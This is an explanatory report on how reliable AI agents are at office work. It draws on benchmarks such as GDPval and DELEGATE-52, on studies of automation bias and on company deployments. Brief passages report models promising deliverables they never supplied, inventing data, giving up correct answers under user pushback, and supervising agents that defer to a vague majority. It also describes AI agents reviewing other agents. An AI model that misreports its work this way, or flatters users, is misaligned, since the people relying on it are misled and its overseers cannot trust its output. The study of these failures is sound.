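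A bigger problem is that preferences don't measure how many errors each deliverable contains. Both may contain mistakes, and the one with the worse mistake may look better. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its layouts and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at calculating correctly and following instructions. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When the researchers told it to check its files thoroughly and look at each page as an image, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

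Graders could also miss errors. A professional needed about 404 minutes to do a task, but graders spent an average of 109 minutes on their first look at it, which is long enough to notice a missing chart but perhaps not to recalculate a spreadsheet. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

### Catastrophic errors in GDPval

Models most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often promised files they did not provide, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. These categories are rough because the researchers gave each loss only one label, based on the grader's explanation, even if the work had several problems.

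The researchers then asked other experts how serious GPT-5's losses were. The experts judged about 3% to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged about another 26% to be bad and unfit for use. In about 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human version.

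The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losses, not of all its work. Graders preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Catastrophic losses were therefore at most about 1.8% of its deliverables. The deliverables that won could also have contained catastrophic errors, but the experts did not rate the severity of errors in those.

GDPval did not rate the human deliverables for severity either, so there is no human rate to compare with the 3%. If professionals made a catastrophic error in one job out of 55, they would be about as dangerous as GPT-5, but at one in 5,000 they would be far safer. The human work was probably better than average, since the professionals who produced it had passed an interview and a background check and each task went through about five reviews. An ordinary office might therefore gain more from the models than the scores suggest.

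But the tasks were easier than a real job in some ways. Each request contained everything the model needed, so it did not have to ask anyone a question. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data, GPT-5 did worse. An invoice agent would often have to work out for itself which price list applied. The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours.

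### Twenty attempts at one statistics problem

GDPval shows which deliverable experts prefer, but not how wrong the other one is. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of errors using a 2016 statistics competition. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. This is difficult because, for example, people who take a drug may already be sicker than people who do not.

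The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect in each of 7,700 datasets. Entrants never saw the datasets. They received written instructions and submitted a script, which the organisers ran on every dataset. The organisers never published the entrants' code, which makes it less likely that a model learned the answers in training.

Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model specialised in programming, and collected 20 separate scripts. They compared these with nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians and nine more that the organisers put together after the competition from the best methods. Their main measure was the root mean squared error:

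RMSE = √[ (1/7,700) · Σ ((estimate − true effect) / σ)² ]

The sum is over all the datasets, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset, a measure of how much the outcome varies. An RMSE of 0.1 means the estimates were typically wrong by about a tenth of a standard deviation. For comparison, researchers usually consider a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

| Number of scripts | Result |
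|---|---|
| 3 | Did not run |
| 8 | About as accurate as the middling entries |
| 4 | Worse than most of the experts, but without extreme errors |
| 5 | RMSE of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion |

The RMSE of the experts' entries varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The model's best scripts did not match the experts' best entries. With only 20 scripts, the true rate of extreme failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

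The RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few huge errors can dominate it. A single dataset with an error of 19 trillion standard deviations would be enough to produce the figure of 219 billion, even if the script got the other 7,699 right. We can therefore tell from the RMSE that the script made at least one enormous error, but not how often it failed.

All eight middling scripts used an existing software package that experts had written for this kind of analysis. The other nine scripts that ran were attempts to program a different method from scratch. Some of them weighted the data incorrectly, and some assumed the relationships were linear although the instructions said they were not. People can make the same mistakes, and Perrett and colleagues acknowledge that people also struggle to program statistical methods.

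### Did the model have the same chance as the experts?

The model probably had less opportunity to correct its work than the statisticians did. Perrett and colleagues describe collecting the 20 scripts but don't mention the model running a script, reading the error message and trying again. A statistician could test her script on practice data before submitting it. Programming agents normally run their own code, so an agent might have fixed the three scripts that did not run, and perhaps the two with errors in the billions.

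The human group was also unusually strong. The statisticians were specialists who chose to enter a competition, and the organisers made their nine later entries knowing which methods had worked. An ordinary company analyst might have made worse errors than these experts, though probably not errors of a hundred billion standard deviations. Newer models have also since replaced the one tested.

These objections weaken the claim that people are better than AI at this task, but they don't account for the variation between scripts. The same model received the same instructions each time, and its work ranged from respectable to useless. A manager who tried it once and got one of the eight good scripts would have had little reason to expect that others would be worse.

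### Loud and silent errors

The largest errors in Perrett's experiment may be the least dangerous in practice, because nobody would believe that a drug changed a patient's blood pressure by a hundred billion standard deviations. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) study agents that set up computer simulations of how atoms move. They sort errors by how much damage the errors do and how easy they are to notice.

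Such a simulation advances in tiny time steps. Suppose a researcher asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), and the agent uses a different value:

- **1 femtosecond.** The simulation takes longer, but the result is still valid. Park and colleagues call this a benign error.
- **3 femtoseconds.** The simulation finishes and produces plausible figures, but the physics is wrong. This is a silent error.
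- **10 femtoseconds.** The simulation crashes at once. This is a loud error.

The largest of these three mistakes does the least harm to users because it leaves them no result to rely on. Someone would have to inspect the simulation script to find the silent error.

Perrett's 20 scripts included both loud and silent errors. The loud errors were in three scripts that did not run and two whose estimates were off by billions, which anyone who looked at the estimates would notice. The silent errors were in the stated uncertainty. Each script had to give a range that would contain the true effect 95% of the time, but nearly all the model's ranges contained it less often. A client who received such a range would think the estimate more certain than it was, and nothing in the report would reveal the problem. Many of the experts' ranges had the same fault, but usually to a lesser degree.

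In GDPval, too, the most common failure was often easy to see. An accountant who asks for a spreadsheet and receives only a promise of one will notice at once. The catastrophic 3% is more worrying because a wrong diagnosis can be as well written as a correct one.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Much office work consists of editing existing documents, such as adding entries to a ledger or reorganising a list of suppliers. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting and Python programming to recipes and sheet music.

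Checking every edit by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers used tasks that can be undone. In one, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the model receives those files and is told to merge them into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

A program then compares the final document with the original and scores it from 0 to 100 on content rather than wording. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

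| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

By the end, the three strongest models had lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 models had lost an average of about 50. The researchers describe the 25-point loss as corrupting 25% of the content, but the score gives more weight to some parts of a document than to others, so a quarter of the words were not necessarily wrong.

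The last column counts runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. These critical failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A typical document therefore stayed nearly perfect for several rounds and then suffered serious damage in a single round, rather than getting slightly worse with each edit. Other documents escaped such damage altogether, as in 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs.

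A short trial can mislead a company choosing between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest did it mostly by altering content. In a ledger, a missing entry may show up because there are fewer lines, but a payment changed from 1,450 to 1,540 looks normal. Better models did much less damage overall, but a larger share of it may be hard to notice.

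### Would a person have done better?

DELEGATE-52 tested only language models in its main experiments, so it does not show how people would have scored. A clerk who split and merged a ledger ten times would probably make mistakes too. But she would be more likely to sort the entries in a spreadsheet, which moves them without retyping, and she could compare the result with the original. The models in those experiments had to write out the changed documents in full and could not see the original when they reversed an edit.

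The final scores of four models fell by an average of 6 points when Laban and colleagues gave them tools to read and write files and run code. GPT-5.4, which still scored highest of the four, dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers used a simple set-up and note that a more sophisticated one might do better. They also left out tasks that a short program could do on its own, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they thought people would not give those to a language model.

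Scores varied a lot with the test conditions and the kind of work. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on a document of about 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read), but 59.9 on one of 10,000 tokens. Removing irrelevant files raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept the content essentially intact. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98 points in 11 of the 52 kinds of work.

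In the test by Laban and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and the version of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Newer models have since come out and probably do better than the table shows, but a company would need to test them on its own documents to know by how much.

### Success half the time and success most of the time

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimates that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 3 hours.

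Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the length of task the model can handle to less than a fifth. If the model were equally likely to fail during each hour's worth of work, the limit at 80% would be about 5 hours, so something other than length must cause some of its failures. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Human time only measures the size of the task here, so the figures do not show how often people would succeed.

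An accounts office needs a success rate far above 80%. At 80%, an agent that paid 500 invoices a week would get 100 of them wrong. METR's longest tasks are much harder than paying an invoice, but a long series of easy steps can also go wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI agent closes a company's accounts for the month in 100 steps and makes an error in 1% of them. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 20-step job, it is about 82%. The same calculation applies to a clerk, but she may notice at step 30 that something went wrong at step 10.

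An agent can also check its own work. The table shows two versions of this check. Both catch and repair 80% of the errors, but the second also turns 1% of correct steps into errors.

| Type of checking | Errors left per step | 20 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 0.2% | 96% | 82% |
| Repairs 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.19% | 79% | 30% |

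Good checking more than doubles the chance of finishing the long job without an error. The second kind of check repairs just as many errors but does more harm than good, because it also introduces errors into correct steps, and there are 99 of those for every wrong one. This is a real danger with models like Claude Haiku 4.5, which abandoned correct arithmetic answers more often than wrong ones when users stated the opposite opinion.

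Real errors do not follow this calculation exactly. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share each time, it would have finished ten round trips with a score of about 56, but it finished with 71.5. One likely reason is that some documents were easy and survived every round, while the difficult ones suffered most of their damage early. An average error rate can therefore overestimate the errors in long, easy jobs and underestimate them in long, difficult ones.

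Self-correction also works better on errors that trigger a warning than on those that don't. An agent that runs a faulty script sees an error message and can try again, but nothing alerts it when it invents an order number. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half of which trigger a warning, and it fixes 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. That leaves 5 errors that triggered a warning and 45 that didn't. The total has fallen by half, but the share of errors that look like correct work has risen from 50% to 90%.

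## Can human or AI reviewers catch the errors?

An agent that checks its own work is most likely to miss the errors that look like correct work. The usual remedy is to have a person or a second AI system review the work before anyone relies on it. Both catch some errors, but people often accept a machine's wrong answers, and different AI systems often make the same errors.

### What automation leaves for people to do

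In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the job. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls do the routine work and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

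Suppose a clerk used to process 500 invoices a week. An agent now processes 480 and passes her the 20 with illegible order numbers or disputed prices, and she also checks the agent's work. The invoices she still processes are all hard, and she gets less of the routine practice that would help her with them. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. A clerk who has matched thousands of invoices knows which suppliers tend to add surcharges, but a successor who has only supervised the agent may not. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the automated plants of her day, which relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand.

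Monitoring is also dull, and Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of the machine's decisions are wrong.

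Some of this applies only to control rooms. An operator may have to take over within seconds, with deteriorated physical skills and little idea of what the plant has been doing. A clerk checking an invoice has time to look up the order, and the invoice doesn't change while she reads it. The half-hour limit comes from watching for rare signals, whereas reading a document at least gives the reviewer something to do.

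The problems of hard cases and lost practice do carry over to reviewing an AI system's text. So does Bainbridge's warning that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. An agent that invents a missing order number similarly hides the fact that the number is missing. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but language models often fail in ways that are hard to notice.

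Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, an office could have its clerks process some invoices each week without the agent. Bainbridge also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would so rarely have to step in.

### Polish doctors without their software

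A study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) is the best-known evidence that professionals may lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months after.

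If the software caused this fall, doctors who were using it part of the time missed adenomas they would previously have found. But the researchers did not randomly assign centres to use the software, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

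The software marks shapes in a video, so the study provides little direct evidence about people who review text. An accounts office could run the equivalent test by having clerks check invoices without the agent, both before the office starts using it and some months later.

### Why fluent errors are hard to see

A typing error is often easy to spot because it conflicts with something else on the page, whereas a fluent false statement can be consistent with everything around it. Readers also treat style as a sign of care. Clumsy sentences and inconsistent figures in a person's report give readers reason to check its claims, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Many lawyers failed to catch invented court cases partly because the cases looked real.

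In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also tended to confuse separate qualities, such as correctness and consistency.

Reviewers may check AI output least when it most needs checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, cite research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even though the advice was less accurate on those tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias grows as answers become harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency itself causes the problem, but found no study that had tested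 this directly.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Automation bias can be strong even when the machine provides no persuasive text. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists put 50 mammograms into standard categories after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

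| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and a clinic might soon stop using a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to wrong advice but don't measure how often they would receive it.

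NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a more recent randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group was given suggestions without errors, and the other was given suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

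The course therefore did not fully protect the physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what it was without AI.

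People accept bad advice from other people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A clerk who trusts a wrong total from an AI agent might also have trusted it from a colleague.

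### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

A reviewer who accepts some wrong answers could still make the work better overall. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. These combinations tended to do worse on decisions than on creating content. They tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the AI systems tested are now old, and modern ones outperform people more often.

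Later medical trials have given similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model gained very little of that advantage, perhaps because they didn't accept its correct answers.

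Better ways for clinicians and AI to work together seem to help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the AI give its opinion either before or after each of 70 clinicians gave theirs. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), but clinicians working with the AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone. These trials used written cases, in which someone had already decided which facts to include. A doctor with a real patient would have to make that decision too.

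*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI reviewers could in theory gain from each other. The researchers gave 3,957 questions, on subjects from factual claims to dangerous plans by AI agents, to 416 paid raters and to models including Claude Sonnet. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Some of their errors were on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers chose tasks on which models did fairly badly, so the potential gain is probably smaller in ordinary work.

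Seeing the AI's suggestions made people worse at correcting it. In one version, Sonnet offered raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. With these suggestions, raters were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without them. The decline barely showed in their overall accuracy because, per 1,000 questions, raters with suggestions corrected about 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors but gave about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was also right. Those extra right answers don't help a company that already has Sonnet's answers and hired reviewers to correct the wrong ones.

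Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of it. They also tried having software choose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for choosing in each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two.

### Calling the agent an employee

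Reviewers may also check differently depending on what their company calls the AI system. In May 2026, researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, published an article on this with Emma Wiles of Boston University. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises the article as finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents this as a general effect.

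*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided 813 managers in finance and human resources into three groups. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions containing errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had written the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the third that a human employee called Alex had. Across the whole sample, the stated author made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome.

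The effect appeared among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on organisational charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Each review's score combined the share of errors the manager caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. In this subgroup, the score was 0.44 when the documents came from an AI tool and about 0.07 (16%) lower when they came from an AI employee. The managers also assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

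They were also more likely to ask for a further review, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money. Half of the subgroup asked for one when the author was an AI tool, and the share was 22 percentage points higher when the author was an AI employee. This could leave a company with two careless reviews in place of a careful one.

If 23% of the 813 belonged to the subgroup, it had fewer than 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each description. That is a small sample for advising companies in general. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern, but none of them reproduced it. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which reports on a July version of the paper, the label barely mattered for most managers.

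The scores across the whole sample may be more worrying. The average for documents from an AI tool was only 0.48, the score a manager would get by catching 48% of the errors and being right about 48% of the flags. Wiles and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI employee that matches invoices to orders and writes approval memos, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs. If managers review its memos as they reviewed these documents, they would miss many errors whether they call it an employee or a tool.

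### Showing sources beside the claims

Sources can make a claim quicker to check, but also make a wrong claim more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested both effects with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and lists its sources beside its answers. In this experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model. Forty-six dermatologists and trainees each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

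Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The sources were a useful signal, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest.

In some cases, CORA was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they saw no support for CORA in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the 23 cases may have involved harder questions on which the physicians were less sure. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a list of sources as proof that somebody has checked an answer.

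The type of support reviewers get probably matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. If an invoice total is linked to the matching line of the purchase order, a clerk can compare the two numbers in seconds. A paragraph about why a surcharge is reasonable is harder to check, because she would have to find the contract to know whether it is true.

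### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can also work out her own answer before looking at the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, probably because a person who has committed to an answer has to notice when the AI's is different.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This figure is not comparable with the radiologists' results, which look much worse, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

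Deciding first does not remove automation bias. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, and they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Deciding first also takes time because the reviewer has to do the whole task, so a company that required it for every invoice would save little by using an agent. The company could instead require it for a random sample of invoices and the largest payments, which would also keep the clerks in practice.

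### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, as Wiles and colleagues did. Suppose it slips 50 faulty invoices into a month's work and the reviewer catches 35, or 70%. If she also finds 14 real errors that month, there were probably about 20 (14 / 0.7), so she missed around six.

The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planting only mistyped totals would make the reviewer look better than she is, so the company would also need to plant silent errors, such as invented order numbers.

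Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people watch more carefully for things that happen often. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A company could reduce the loss of trust by telling reviewers soon afterwards which errors it had planted. The case for planting errors to measure reviewing is stronger than the case for planting them to improve it.

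### Two checkers and the errors they share

An AI reviewer does not get bored, and it can catch errors that people miss. On 15.5% of the questions in Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet was right and the majority of unaided raters was wrong. For a Gemini model, the figure was 14.2%. Physicians in Chanda's study corrected 110 answers after seeing CORA's, and radiologists with software found more cancers in the Swedish screening trial.

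AI reviewers also miss many errors. GPT-5.4 found only 38.8% of the wrong words that researchers had planted in newspaper articles, and three rounds of AI review left 14 invented cases in a lawyer's brief.

Using several reviewers helps less if they miss the same things. If two checkers each miss 10% of faulty invoices, 1% get past both when their misses are independent and 10% when their misses are identical. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

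m² + φ · m(1 − m)

Here *m* is the share that each checker misses, and φ is the correlation between their errors. φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The table applies these correlations to 1,000 faulty invoices:

| Second checker | Correlation of errors | Faulty invoices that get past both |
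|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 0 | 10 |
| A person checking a model | 0.41 | 47 |
| A different company's model | 0.60 | 64 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 100 |

A second model from another company would still catch 36 of the 100 faulty invoices that the first missed. A person who was as accurate as the model and didn't see its answers would catch 53. The correlations come from difficult questions that people and models often got wrong, so the figures for invoices are only illustrative. But they agree with the results on the ARC puzzles, where two models had difficulty with the same puzzles more often than a model and a person did.

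Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a large number of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it appears. A company that pays an invoice whenever two agents reach the same total will sometimes pay a wrong total.

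### When agents supervise other agents

Some companies now have a senior agent that reads other agents' reports and makes the final decision. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how carefully eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did this. It based its tasks on three institutions in which a senior person must weigh other people's work.

In the court task, the agent acted as a judge and wrote a ruling. The researchers changed one fact in a lawyer's argument, such as what the lower court had decided, but left the correct version in the case record. The false fact appeared in only 2.9% of rulings. This result is encouraging for invoices, where the agent can also check a claim against a record. However, a ruling that never mentioned the fact counted as avoiding the error, so the agents did not necessarily notice the error in the other 97%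 of cases.

They did worse when they had to judge the quality of a report. In the parliamentary task, the agent wrote up evidence from witnesses. Some of the witnesses' claims came with two limitations, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, the agent left out both limitations for 20% to 65% of the claims it cited. A manager reading the final report would then mistake a tentative finding for a firm one.

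In the peer review task, one agent read a scientific paper and four reviews of it and recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent received the recommendation, the paper and the reviews, and made the decision. In the difficult version, three vague reviews argued against the decision the paper had actually received, and one detailed review supported that decision. The second agent's decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time on average, ranging from 20% with Claude Opus 5 to 71% with GLM-5.3.

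Following the majority is not always a mistake. The real decision on a paper may have been wrong, and models sometimes disagreed with it when they saw the paper without any reviews. Xie and colleagues subtracted this disagreement and found that the reviews still added 17 percentage points on average, with nothing added for Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Some senior agents might therefore approve payment of an invoice if three agents report that it "looks fine" and a fourth reports that the goods never arrived.

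The second level of supervision made almost no difference, as the final decision matched the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Both agents ran on the same model and read the same documents, so the second had little reason to reach a different conclusion. A record of these decisions would show two approvals for each paper, although the first agent had decided nearly all of them.

Xie and colleagues also tried telling the agents their duties, including that the final decision-maker should decide independently and override a recommendation that merely counted votes. This reduced the share of decisions that followed the vague majority from 48% to 28%. But when the majority had written the detailed reviews and argued for the real outcome, agreement with it also fell, from 99% to 91%, so the more independent agents also rejected some advice they probably should have taken.

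## What has happened where organisations handed work to AI?

In an experiment, researchers can plant an error and see who catches it, but a company that hands work to AI usually changes other things at the same time, such as its staffing, and may never count the errors. Still, four organisations have disclosed enough to show what they handed over and what happened next. The public accounts describe a language model at only two of them, IBM and a software company.

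| Organisation | Work handed over | Type of system | Published measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Screening and routing customer calls | Voice bot of unknown type | None | The bank announced 45 job cuts, then withdrew them |
| IBM | Answering employees' questions about pay, leave and benefits | Older chatbots, later language models | Employee satisfaction | Satisfaction fell to −35, then rose to +74 |
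| Ford | Some checks on vehicle quality | AI cameras and other automated systems | Owners' reports of problems with new cars | Ford hired or promoted about 350 experienced engineers, and its ranking rose |
| A mid-sized software company | Writing most of its code and reviewing much of it | Language models | Share of code changes accepted and later undone | Output per developer doubled, and the share undone stayed flat |

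### Bank calls and personnel questions

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and routed them to a suitable specialist. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff because the bot had reduced the number of calls.

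The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) claimed a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, but its staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union also says the bank never provided evidence for its claim. In August the bank withdrew the job cuts and apologised. In a statement in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that it should have assessed the roles more thoroughly.

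The only documented error here is the managers' staffing forecast. Neither side has published how often the bot sent callers to the wrong place, or how often people had done so before. The case shows the risk of cutting jobs before checking what a system has achieved, but it provides no evidence about hallucination or sycophancy.

IBM started building chatbots for personnel questions in 2016 and later combined them into one system, AskHR. IBM's *AskHR* says that soon after the launch the company withdrew dedicated personnel support from its 21,000 first-line managers and closed the global email address and phone number. Over the next year, satisfaction fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100. It has since risen to +74. IBM attributes the recovery partly to faster access to a human expert, and also to instant help with repetitive tasks and the addition of generative AI.

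The early fall probably had little to do with language models. Jon Lester, who runs IBM's personnel technology, says in UNLEASH's *IBM* (2026) that AskHR first used an older kind of language processing and later moved to language models.

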